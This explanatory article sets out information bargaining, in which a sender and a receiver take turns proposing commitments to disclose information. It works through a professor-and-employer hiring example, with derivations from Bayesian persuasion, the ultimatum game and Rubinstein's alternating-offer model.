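# Alternating-offer bargaining over commitments to disclose information, with a default policy if the offer is rejected

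## What are the two sides bargaining over, and what happens without a deal?

Alternating-offer bargaining over disclosure commitments is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A sender and a receiver negotiate over how the sender will report a fact that only the sender will later observe. The receiver then has to make a decision that affects both. The two sides take turns proposing a reporting rule before either knows the fact. If they never agree, the default policy is that the receiver ignores whatever the sender reports and acts on what it already believed.

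Suppose a professor recommends graduates to an employer. The professor wants the graduates to find jobs, and the employer wants to hire only the good ones. Both gain if the recommendations carry some information, but they disagree about how much. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, with numbers small enough to work by hand, to connect the theory of bargaining with the theory of communication between parties whose interests conflict.

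### The hiring example

One third of the candidates are strong and two thirds are weak. The professor can tell them apart, but the employer can't. The professor earns 1 for every candidate the employer hires, strong or weak. The employer earns 1 from a strong hire and loses 1 on a weak one. Neither side earns anything from a candidate who isn't hired.

The employer starts with a prior belief, the probability it gives to each state of the world before it hears any report. Here, it believes a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of being strong. Hiring on the prior alone would give the employer an average payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 per candidate, so it hires nobody, and both sides get their default payoff of 0.

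### Talk that binds nobody

Suppose the professor simply talks. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals, so a message matters only through what the receiver then does. The sender learns the state and sends a message, and then the receiver acts.

A receiver who hears a message revises its prior into a posterior belief by Bayes's rule:

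posterior probability of a state = (prior probability of the state × probability of this report in that state) ÷ (overall probability of this report)

To apply the rule, the receiver needs to know how often the sender would give this report in each state. In a cheap-talk game, the sender hasn't committed to these frequencies, so the receiver has to infer them from the sender's incentives.

The classic analysis is that of Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They let the state be a number and showed that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only the interval in which the number lies. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, works through a version in which the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action higher than that by a fixed bias. With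 a bias of 0.1, his equations allow at most two intervals, with the border at 0.3. The receiver answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the midpoints. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, and so has no reason to shade the report. With a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two intervals can survive. Under further assumptions, Sobel and Crawford found that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected; the theorem itself stands.)

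Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver acts on its prior. Neither side can gain by changing course alone, because the receiver learns nothing from the messages and the sender cannot influence a receiver who ignores them. Wolitzky notes that this is the only kind of equilibrium in some games, such as one in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions.

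The professor is such a sender. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. If one report led to a job more often than another, the professor would use the better one for every candidate, so all the reports in use must give the same chance of a job. The employer's posteriors must average to the prior of one third, so at least one report leaves the employer's belief at one third or below, and the employer refuses after that report. All the other reports in use must then end in refusal too, so talk without commitment gives both sides their default payoffs, 0 and 0.

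This result holds only if nobody can check the reports. Sobel uses a separate term, the verifiable-information game, for cases in which each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. If strong candidates had a certificate that weak ones could not get, the professor would always show it, and the employer would infer that a candidate without one was weak. The employer would then hire only the strong third of candidates, without negotiation.

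### A rule fixed in advance

A disclosure commitment is a binding rule that gives the probability of each report in each state of the world. The sender accepts it before the facts are known. Economists also call it a signalling scheme. Lin and colleagues break the commitment assumption into three parts: the sender settles on the rule before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then draws its reports from it. The last part is demanding because a professor looking at a weak candidate, for example, would always gain by calling that candidate strong, whatever the rule prescribes.

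The standard treatment is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). Its example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and who convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses in advance what investigation to run and must by law report the result in full. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She gains nothing from it, because she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

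Kamenica and Gentzkow give real-world examples of such commitment: schools that adopt a coarse grading policy, prosecutors with a legal duty to disclose evidence, and medical journals that require trials to be registered before they enrol patients. They add that firms and university departments use contracts or reputation to commit to what information they will collect for reviews. Wolitzky, however, remarks that the assumption of commitment is often inappropriate. For the professor and the employer, the nearest equivalent is probably a published grading policy.

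### Which rules will the employer follow?

Two reports, "strong" and "weak", are enough here, even though a professor could use a dozen grades. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that nothing is lost by considering only rules in which each report is a recommended action that the receiver follows. If the employer would hire on an A or a B, the professor may as well say "hire" in both cases.

The condition that the receiver does best by following each recommendation, once it has updated its belief, goes by the name of obedience. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′, it requires

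Σₛ μ₀(s) · φ(a | s) · [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the states s, μ₀(s) is the prior probability of the state, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and r is the receiver's payoff. In words, across all the occasions on which the sender recommends a, the receiver must on average do at least as well with a as with a′.

The professor and the employer both want strong candidates to get jobs, so Lin and colleagues have the professor always report a strong candidate as strong. The two sides then disagree only about the misreport rate η, the probability that the professor reports a weak candidate as strong. The professor discloses fully at η = 0 and reports every candidate as strong at η = 1.

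After a "strong" report, Bayes's rule gives the employer the posterior

Pr(strong | "strong") = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × η) = 1/(1 + 2η)

The employer is willing to hire if this is at least 1/2, which means η ≤ 1/2. The obedience inequality for the recommendation to hire, 1/3 − (2/3)η ≥ 0, gives the same limit. The inequality for the recommendation not to hire, (2/3)(1 − η) ≥ 0, always holds because only weak candidates get a "weak" report.

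As long as η stays within the limit, the employer hires everyone whom the professor calls strong. That is a share 1/3 + (2/3)η of all candidates, and the professor earns 1 on each. The employer gains on the strong third and loses on the misreported weak ones. Per candidate, the payoffs are

- professor: (1 + 2η)/3
- employer: (1 − 2η)/3

It may help to picture 300 candidates, 100 strong and 200 weak.

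| Misreport rate η | "Strong" reports per 300 candidates | Chance that such a candidate is strong | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 150 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 250 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The professor's payoff rises steadily with η up to 1/2. Above 1/2 it drops to zero because the employer stops hiring. At exactly 1/2 the employer is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Without that assumption, the professor could set η slightly below 1/2 and get almost the same payoff. No other reporting rule would earn the professor more than 2/3, because the employer will not knowingly accept a pool of hires with more weak candidates than strong ones, and there are only 100 strong candidates.

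None of this requires full commitment. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) models a sender whose report comes from the committed rule with probability ρ, and otherwise from a rule the sender privately revised after learning the state. When nobody can verify the reports, ρ = 0 is cheap talk and ρ = 1 is the full commitment of Kamenica and Gentzkow. In the paper, the persuasion threshold is the belief at which the receiver switches actions, which is 1/2 in the hiring example.

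With the hiring numbers in that model, a professor who is free to revise will call every weak candidate strong, so the overall misreport rate cannot fall below 1 − ρ. The employer listens only if that rate is at most 1/2, so ρ must be at least 1/2. If ρ = 0.8, the professor can still reach the preferred rate of 1/2 by promising to misreport 3/8 of weak candidates, since 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2. But the lowest overall rate the employer can get is now 0.2, which is worth (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2 to the employer, compared with 1/3 under full commitment. Moderately weak commitment therefore leaves the professor's best payoff unchanged but rules out the deals the employer would like best.

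### A pie of two thirds

The two payoffs sum to (1 + 2η)/3 + (1 − 2η)/3 = 2/3, regardless of the misreport rate η. Between full disclosure and the obedience limit, changing η therefore only moves value from one side to the other, so the problem resembles dividing a sum of money.

With the professor's payoff on the horizontal axis and the employer's on the vertical axis, the payoffs that the two can reach through obedient rules fill a triangle. Its corners are the default at (0, 0), full disclosure at (1/3, 1/3) and the professor's favourite rule at (2/3, 0). The rules with η from 0 to 1/2 lie along the edge between the last two corners. Points off that edge come from wasteful rules, such as ones under which the professor sometimes reports a strong candidate as weak, and both sides could do better under another rule.

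If the employer could make binding commitments too, the outcomes that leave each side at least as well off as no deal would still form the same triangle. For example, a promise to hire everybody would give the professor 1 and the employer −1/3, which is less than the employer gets without a deal.

This setup fits the textbook definition of a bargaining game, which Lin and colleagues adopt. The game consists of a set of payoff pairs that the players can agree on and a disagreement point, the pair they receive if they fail to agree. At least one agreement must be strictly better for both players than disagreement. In the hiring example, full disclosure meets this requirement because it gives each player 1/3, while disagreement gives each 0. The disagreement point makes refusal possible, and Lin and colleagues find that the ordinary persuasion problem already has one. The receiver can always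 ignore the reports and act on its prior, which determines both sides' payoffs. The sender can also produce this outcome alone by sending the same report in every state.

Two people sharing 100 coins can choose any split, but the range is narrower in the hiring example. The employer can never get more than 1/3, half of the total, because its best rule is full disclosure, and the professor also gains from every strong candidate it hires. The possible splits therefore range from an equal one to one that gives the professor everything.

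### One offer, take it or leave it

In the ultimatum game, a simple form of bargaining, a proposer makes a single offer to split a sum of, say, 100 coins with a responder. They divide the coins as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise.

Many outcomes of this game are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 50 coins. The proposer's best reply is to offer 50, and the responder then has no reason to change the plan. But the plan relies on a threat the responder would not want to carry out, because a player who cares only about coins would accept an offer of 10.

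Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It is a set of strategies in which every player does best from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. To find one, work backwards from the end. The responder will accept any positive number of coins, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99. An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, and there is a second equilibrium in which the responder accepts it and the proposer keeps all 100. If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, only the equilibrium with an offer of 0 survives, since the proposer could always shave a little more off any positive offer. (Experiments with people show that a sense of fairness can weaken the proposer's hold, but the definition assumes players who want only money.)

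If the professor makes a single offer of η, the employer accepts any rate up to 1/2, because its payoff of (1 − 2η)/3 is then at least its default of 0. The professor therefore offers 1/2 and gets the whole 2/3. Lin and colleagues point out that the ordinary persuasion problem has the same outcome, and they interpret that problem as roughly an ultimatum game with the sender as proposer.

The employer might announce beforehand that it will ignore every report unless the professor agrees to full disclosure. If the professor believed this, the best reply would be to offer full disclosure (η = 0), which gives each side 1/3. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but they fail the stricter test in the same way as the demand for 50 coins. If the professor offered η = 0.4 instead, the employer would get 1/15 per candidate by listening and 0 by carrying out the threat. The professor makes the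 only offer here, so the employer can't gain by waiting for a better one. In the alternating protocol, the employer can refuse an offer and then make the next one itself.

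## How does a round of the protocol work when each side can propose?

The employer has nothing to report, so only the professor can commit to a disclosure rule. In Lin and colleagues' protocol, the employer's proposal is based on a promise to follow the professor's reports if the professor commits to a rule the employer likes, and to ignore them otherwise. Lin and colleagues describe the rules most fully in their instructions to the language models that played both roles.

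### The rules

A coin flip decides who proposes first. When the professor proposes, the round has two steps:

1. The professor commits to a disclosure rule, which in the hiring example means a misreport rate η.
2. The employer decides how it will act on the reports. It accepts by agreeing to update its belief after each report and do what then looks best. It rejects by choosing the default policy.

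When the employer proposes, the steps are these:

1. The employer names a disclosure rule. It declares that it will follow the reports if the professor commits to a rule that gives the employer at least as high an expected payoff as the named one, and that otherwise it will play the default policy.
2. The professor commits to a rule, either the named one or any other.

The employer's proposal therefore sets a minimum payoff for the employer. If the employer proposes η = 1/4, which is worth 1/6 per candidate to the employer, then any misreport rate from 0 to 1/4 meets the condition. The professor will choose 1/4 because it gives the professor the highest payoff in that range. In a problem with more states or actions, the professor might find a different rule that gives the employer the same 1/6 and the professor a higher payoff, and that would also count as agreement under the protocol.

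If a round ends without agreement, the two sides swap roles. The talks also have a 0.1 chance of stopping each round, and they always stop after ten rounds. If both sides rejected every offer, they would reach the tenth round with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and would play 6.5 rounds on average.

Hiring begins only after the talks end. A computer then draws a series of candidates, and both sides carry out the policies they last declared, without making new decisions. Rejecting an offer therefore has no direct effect on payoffs, but it risks ending the talks without a deal. Each side can calculate both expected payoffs from the prior and the declared policies, so they don't need a trial run.

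An employer responding to an offer may also choose a third policy, such as hiring only half of the candidates the professor calls strong. As the rules are worded, this is not an agreement, but the players would still carry it out if the talks stopped there. In a single round, this policy would only halve the employer's gain from following the reports, so the calculations below omit it.

### One round, two answers

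If there is only one round and the professor proposes, the game is again the single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The professor commits to η = 1/2 and gets 2/3, and the employer gets 0.

The professor gets 2/3 in every equilibrium, even without assuming that an indifferent employer hires. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, this assumption is unnecessary if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. The hiring example meets this condition because hiring is the only best action when the employer's belief is above 1/2, and refusing is the only best action when it is below 1/2. If the employer refused at exactly 1/2, the professor would want to bring the belief as close to 1/2 as possible while keeping it above 1/2, so no offer would be the best one.

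Now suppose the employer proposes and is bound by its proposal. If it demands a rate η, the professor can comply and get (1 + 2η)/3, or refuse to comply and get 0. Complying gives the professor at least 1/3 at any rate, so the professor accepts every demand. The employer's payoff, (1 − 2η)/3, is highest at η = 0, so it demands full disclosure and each side gets 1/3. The professor strictly prefers this deal to the default, so there is no tie to break.

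| Who proposes in the only round | Misreport rate η | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Employer, with a binding promise | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin flip (average of the two) | – | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The promise has to be binding. Otherwise the employer would reconsider, and its threat would fail as it did in the single-offer game. Lin and colleagues prevent this by having the receiver commit to a complete plan before the sender moves. The plan specifies what the receiver will do for every rule the sender might choose and every report that might follow. A later section covers whether such a threat is believable without this commitment.

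In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the receiver also commits publicly to a decision rule, which can depend on both the information structure the sender picks and the resulting belief. Without this commitment, the receiver would respond to the belief alone. The employer's proposal in the protocol is a simple rule of this kind, under which the employer either follows the reports or ignores them.

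### Information and the right to propose

In ordinary Bayesian persuasion, the sender knows the facts and makes the only offer. Lin and colleagues call these the informational advantage and the first-proposer advantage. They argue that earlier studies conflated the two, and that most of the sender's leverage comes from the right to propose.

The one-round solutions support them, at least for the hiring example. The professor holds the information in both cases, so changing the proposer alone moves 1/3 per candidate from one side to the other. If the employer could assess candidates itself, it would hire only the strong third, which again gives each side 1/3. So a professor who has the information but not the right to propose earns no more than if the employer had the information too.

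The prosecutor and the judge from the previous section give a similar result. If the judge could make a binding demand, she would insist on an investigation that always uncovered the truth. She would then be right every time, and the prosecutor's conviction rate would fall from 60% to 30%. But in both examples the sender always wants the same action, and the balance between the two advantages could be different when the sender's preferred action varies.

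The advantages also depend on each other. The professor benefits from proposing only because the employer lacks information. If the employer could assess candidates itself, its default payoff would already be 1/3, the most it can ever get, and the professor's right to propose would be worthless.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a sender who deals repeatedly with the same receiver doesn't automatically get to make the only offer. Something has to secure that position, which they call a commitment device. They think markets often lack one, and in that case they expect a receiver who understands the sender's interests to start bargaining. Their experiments, which all use language models, don't directly test this prediction about real negotiations.

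They also sketch a way to remove the first-proposer advantage. Both sides declare their policies at the same time, see each other's, and revise. The proposal defines a joint commitment as a pair of policies that neither side would revise further. This definition doesn't specify how the sides revise, so it doesn't by itself determine a misreport rate.

### Many rounds with the same proposer

More rounds don't help the responder if the same side always proposes. Suppose the professor makes every offer, for up to ten rounds. In the tenth round, the employer accepts η = 1/2, which is worth 0 to the employer. Refusing in the ninth round is also worth 0, whether the talks stop or continue to the tenth. The employer therefore accepts η = 1/2 in the ninth round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

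The result doesn't depend on the limit of ten. Let v be the most that the employer could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium in which the professor always proposes. If the employer refuses an offer, it can expect at most 0.9v, because the talks continue with probability 0.9. The professor never needs to offer more than that, so v is at most 0.9v, which means v must be 0.

The result holds just as firmly if the employer makes every offer and is bound by what it says. Accepting full disclosure now gives the professor 1/3. Refusing is worth 0.3, because it leaves a 0.9 chance of facing the same demand again, so the professor accepts at once.

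A responder has reason to refuse an offer only if something better may follow, and nothing better ever does if the same side always proposes. Alternating roles can make refusing worthwhile because the responder may soon get to propose. The next section works out the resulting deal.

### The satisfaction check

A receiver can also bargain without a formal turn as proposer. Lin and colleagues describe a decision rule they call a satisfaction check. Once the sender has committed to a disclosure rule, the receiver

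1. works out both sides' expected payoffs if it follows the reports;
2. works out both sides' expected payoffs if it ignores them;
3. applies a test to these figures, and follows the reports only if the disclosure rule passes.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a receiver that follows the reports only if it earns at least as much as the sender. In the hiring example this requires (1 − 2η)/3 ≥ (1 + 2η)/3, which only η = 0 satisfies, so demanding equal shares means demanding full disclosure. A demand for strictly more than the sender earns could never be met, because every hire is worth 1 to the professor and at most 1 to the employer. Another of their tests applies to the disclosure rule itself and accepts only complete honesty, which here has the same effect as demanding equal shares. A less demanding employer might ask for 1/6, a quarter of the total of 2/3, and would then accept a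 misreport rate of up to 1/4.

The employer proposes by announcing a satisfaction check in advance. A professor who doesn't know about the check will offer η = 1/2 and be refused, and both sides get nothing from that round. Lin and colleagues defend such a refusal as rational in a long relationship, since it shows the sender that the receiver wants more information in future. If the professor knows the check beforehand, the best reply is to pass it at the least loss to the professor, and no refusal is needed.

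*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by four of the same researchers, had already dealt with a receiver's threat of this kind, using an earlier version of the hiring example with recommendation letters. It required the sender to meet a stricter form of obedience, in which following a recommendation must give the receiver a larger gain. With the hiring numbers, if the employer had to gain at least 0.2 on the average recommended hire, the limit on η would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and the professor would get 5/9 and the employer 1/9.

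### A known threshold works like an offer

Lin and colleagues cite *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) on the power of an announced test. In that model, each player has a share it offers as proposer and a smallest share it accepts as responder. Lin and colleagues quote the paper's remark that if the proposer knows the responder's minimum perfectly, "it is in fact the responder who makes the offer". The proposer can do no better than match that minimum, so the minimum determines the split.

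The remark comes from an endnote in which Nowak and colleagues explain why they excluded players who demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. With such players and perfect knowledge, they expected evolution to lead proposers to offer almost the whole sum, which they considered perhaps unrealistic.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) removed that restriction and gave proposers a fixed chance of seeing the responder's threshold. When proposers always saw it, the two sides' outcomes were swapped compared with the game in which they never did, so the responder had the strong position. In *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen, 2007), responders likewise get a larger share when proposers can learn their thresholds more reliably and more cheaply. A responder in these models can't back down from a threshold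 because it is a fixed trait, whereas an employer needs a binding promise to be equally firm.

People don't fully follow this logic. Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, let human proposers look up the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. In theory, the responder should then get the larger share. Most proposers who looked matched the minimum only when it was half the sum or less. This reluctance to offer more than half might matter less in the hiring example, where even full disclosure gives the employer exactly half the total, though the experiment was about dividing money, not about reporting rules.

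### What the employer has to know

Lin and colleagues add one assumption to the usual persuasion model, which is that the receiver knows the sender's payoffs. They note that earlier work left this unspecified. They consider the assumption weak because the sender already knows the receiver's payoffs, so it only makes their knowledge symmetric.

The employer needs this knowledge to compare shares and to know how much it can safely demand, but not to judge an offer by its own payoff. Suppose any deal reduces the professor's payoff by 0.4 per candidate because of the time spent on assessments. Full disclosure would then give the professor 1/3 − 0.4, which is negative, so the professor would refuse it. An employer that knew about this reduction would ask for η = 0.1, which just offsets it, and would earn 4/15 per candidate. An employer that didn't know might demand full disclosure and end up with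 the default payoff of 0.

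## Which commitment gets agreed when the roles alternate?

When the roles alternate, the professor and the employer settle on nearly full disclosure. If talks have a 0.9 chance of continuing after each refusal, with no limit on rounds, the employer proposes a misreport rate of 0 and the professor proposes 0.05. Whoever goes first, the other accepts at once. The reasoning comes from a model of two people dividing a sum of money, where it is easier to follow.

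### Two rounds of offers

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, builds the model up from the ultimatum game. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a sum of 1. If Ann makes the only offer, she keeps everything. Now suppose Bob can refuse and make one counter-offer, after which the game ends. In that last round, Bob makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so he would keep everything. If he loses nothing by waiting, he rejects any first-round offer of less than the whole sum, and Ann gets 0 whatever she offers.

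The result is less extreme if the players are impatient. Suppose each player values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is called the discount factor, and it is higher for more patient players. Bob can still get 1 in the next round by refusing, but that is worth only δ to him now, so Ann offers him δ and keeps 1 − δ. If δ is 0.9, Ann keeps 0.1.

According to the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), the economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study alternating offers. He worked backwards from a final round, as in the example above. When his models had no final round, he assumed preferences that made one player give in at some known point, and worked backwards from there.

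### No last round

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein solved the version of the game that has no last round. Backward induction doesn't work in this version because it has to start from a last round. But whenever Ann proposes, she faces exactly the same situation as the last time she proposed, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same offer.

Let x be Ann's share when she proposes, and y her share when Bob proposes. Ann's discount factor is δ_A and Bob's is δ_B. Two conditions determine the shares:

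- Bob is indifferent between accepting Ann's offer and waiting to make his own: 1 − x = δ_B(1 − y)
- Ann is indifferent between accepting Bob's offer and waiting to make her own: y = δ_A·x

Each offer has to leave the responder indifferent between accepting and refusing. If Ann offered Bob more than he could get by waiting, she could cut the offer slightly and he would still accept. If she offered less, he would refuse and then propose y for her, which she would accept. Discounted to the present, that is worth δ_A·y = δ_A²·x to her, which is less than x. Osborne shows that checking single departures like these is enough here, because endless disagreement is the worst outcome for both players.

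Putting the second condition into the first gives the shares when Ann proposes:

- Ann: x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B)
- Bob: 1 − x = δ_B(1 − δ_A)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B)

If both players have the same discount factor δ, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, these shares are 0.526 and 0.474. The difference disappears as δ approaches 1.

Unequal patience can matter much more. If δ_A is 0.9 and δ_B is 0.8, Ann gets 0.714 when she proposes and still gets 0.643 when Bob does. Bob loses more by waiting, so he settles for less in either role.

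### Why there is only one answer

These calculations find one equilibrium by assuming that the players never change their offers. Binmore and colleagues consider this assumption hard to justify. It would mean, for example, that if Ann was supposed to offer an equal split but had demanded 60% every time so far, Bob would still expect the equal split next time. Rubinstein's theorem doesn't need the assumption. It shows that this pair of strategies is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when the players can use strategies that depend on the whole history of offers.

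Rasmusen (2001) says that Rubinstein's proof is difficult because it covers a very general class of bargaining costs. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a simpler proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which is mainly about a firm that can switch between rival workers. With equal discount factors, the argument takes a few lines. Let M be the highest share that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and m the lowest.

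- A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and can get at most M, which is worth δM now. The responder therefore accepts anything above δM, so a proposer can always secure about 1 − δM. This means m is at least 1 − δM.
- A responder who refuses also gets at least m in the next round, which is worth δm now, and so never accepts less than that. The proposer can't do better by provoking a refusal, so M is at most 1 − δm.

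The gap between M and m is therefore at most δ times itself, and since δ is below 1, the gap must be zero. Every equilibrium gives the proposer the same share, and solving M = 1 − δM gives 1/(1 + δ) again.

Binmore and colleagues also describe cases in which the result fails. If the players must divide a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, because a player loses less by waiting a round than by conceding a cent. This is unlikely to matter in the hiring example, where a refusal risks a tenth of the payoff and the professor can set the misreport rate as finely as needed. A third bargainer is a more serious problem. In an example by Shaked, where three players take turns proposing and all must agree, any division can be an equilibrium outcome once δ is at least 1/2.

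The result changes if each round reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a fraction. If Ann goes first and loses less per round than Bob, she gets everything, however small the difference. If she loses more, she gets only the amount Bob loses per round. If they lose the same amount, there are many equilibria, and when that amount is small, some of them involve delay. The nearly equal split therefore depends on refusals reducing what both sides stand to gain by a similar fraction.

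### A risk of breakdown instead of impatience

In the hiring protocol nobody is impatient. A refusal is costly only because the talks may stop before the next offer. Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that this makes almost no difference to the analysis. Suppose the talks continue with probability δ after a refusal, and otherwise break down and leave both sides with 0. For a responder, refusing is then worth

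δ × (payoff in the next round) + (1 − δ) × 0

which is the same as the value of waiting for an impatient player with discount factor δ. The indifference conditions don't change, and neither do the shares. If breakdown left the players with something other than 0, the same conditions would apply to what each gains over that amount.

The professor and the employer face the same risk of breakdown, so the equal-patience formula applies to them. The payoffs must now reflect the players' attitudes to risk, because refusing an offer is a gamble rather than a delay. The hiring example assumes that both sides care only about their average payoff.

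The result also depends on what "breakdown" means. *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) considers talks in which the last offer becomes final when time runs out, but the responder can still accept it. He argues that a fed-up negotiator would sensibly accept that offer if it is better than nothing. In his model, impatient players still agree immediately on Rubinstein's shares, but players who are patient enough keep demanding the whole sum until the talks stop.

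This change would hurt the employer. Suppose the professor makes the first offer, there is no limit on rounds, and each refusal has a 0.1 probability of ending the talks and making the last offer final. The professor can insist on η = 1/2 and the employer on full disclosure, each refusing the other's offer until the talks stop. The professor's offer is then the final one with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 53%. This guarantees the professor an average of 0.509 and the employer 0.158. Since these add up to 2/3, the most the two can get together, neither side can get more in any equilibrium. Under Lin and colleagues' rules, an employer who refuses an offer commits to ignoring the reports if the talks stop. A refusal then puts the professor's payoff at risk too, so the professor makes more generous offers.

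### The hiring example without a limit on rounds

The professor and the employer have a total payoff of 2/3 to divide. If they could divide it in any way, Rubinstein's formula with δ = 0.9 would give the proposer 0.351 and the responder 0.316. The professor can propose a rule under which the professor gets 0.351. The employer has no such rule to propose, because even full disclosure gives the employer only 1/3, and a payoff of 0.351 would require a negative misreport rate.

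The employer therefore proposes full disclosure, the best rule it can get. This changes what the professor has to offer:

1. If the employer refuses the professor's offer, it gets 1/3 with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.300.
2. The professor offers exactly that. Solving (1 − 2η)/3 = 0.3 gives η = 0.05, and the professor gets the remaining 0.367.
3. If the professor refuses the employer's demand for full disclosure, the professor gets 0.367 with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.330. Accepting is worth 0.333, so the professor accepts.

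In a pool of 300 candidates, 200 of them weak, the professor would call ten weak candidates strong if the professor made the first offer and none if the employer made it. In the single-offer game, the professor calls 100 weak candidates strong.

Shaked and Sutton's method shows that this is again the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. If some equilibrium gave the employer less than 1/3 as proposer, full disclosure would not limit its demands, and the usual argument would give it at least (2/3)/(1 + δ). That exceeds 1/3 for any δ below 1, a contradiction.

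The same steps work for any continuation probability. The employer always proposes full disclosure, and the professor proposes η = (1 − δ)/2.

| Continuation probability δ | Professor's proposed rate η | Professor's payoff if the professor opens | Employer's payoff if the professor opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.367 | 0.300 |
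| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.337 | 0.330 |

When δ = 0, a refusal always ends the talks, so the professor's offer is take-it-or-leave-it and the result is the same as in ordinary persuasion. As δ approaches 1, both sides propose full disclosure.

In the one-round game, changing who proposes shifts a payoff of 1/3 per candidate from one side to the other. When the roles alternate, changing who proposes first shifts (1 − δ)/3, which is a tenth as much at δ = 0.9. This further supports Lin and colleagues' view that most of the sender's leverage comes from making the only offer.

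However, the professor has only a weak reason to accept full disclosure. Accepting rather than refusing gains the professor (1 − δ)²/3 per candidate, which at δ = 0.9 is about 0.003, or one hire per 300 candidates. A professor who miscalculated slightly or resented the demand might well refuse. As before, the employer must also be bound by its demand for the rest of the round.

### A tenth and final round

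Lin and colleagues use a random stopping time so that the players cannot predict when the talks will end. But both players know about the ten-round limit, so they can work backwards from the last round.

If the professor opens, the employer makes the tenth offer, demands full disclosure and gets 1/3. In the ninth round the professor has to offer the employer 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.300, which again means η = 0.05. In the eighth round the employer can demand full disclosure, because refusing would bring the professor only 0.330. The same two offers repeat back to the first round, so the cap does not affect the outcome.

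The outcome is different if the employer opens, because the professor then makes the tenth offer. The professor would propose η = 1/2 in that round and take the whole 2/3. In the ninth round, the employer must therefore offer the professor 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.600, which leaves 0.067 for itself. In the eighth, the professor needs to offer the employer only 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.060. The table continues this calculation back to the first round.

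| Round | Proposer | Proposed rate η | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Professor | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| 9 | Employer | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 8 | Professor | 0.410 | 0.607 | 0.060 |
| 7 | Employer | 0.319 | 0.546 | 0.121 |
| 6 | Professor | 0.337 | 0.558 | 0.109 |
| 5 | Employer | 0.253 | 0.502 | 0.164 |
| 4 | Professor | 0.278 | 0.519 | 0.148 |
| 3 | Employer | 0.200 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
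| 2 | Professor | 0.230 | 0.487 | 0.180 |
| 1 | Employer | 0.157 | 0.438 | 0.229 |

The professor accepts the employer's first offer, so the players never reach the later rounds, but those rounds still determine the deal. The employer gets 0.229 instead of 0.333, even though the tenth round is unlikely to arrive.

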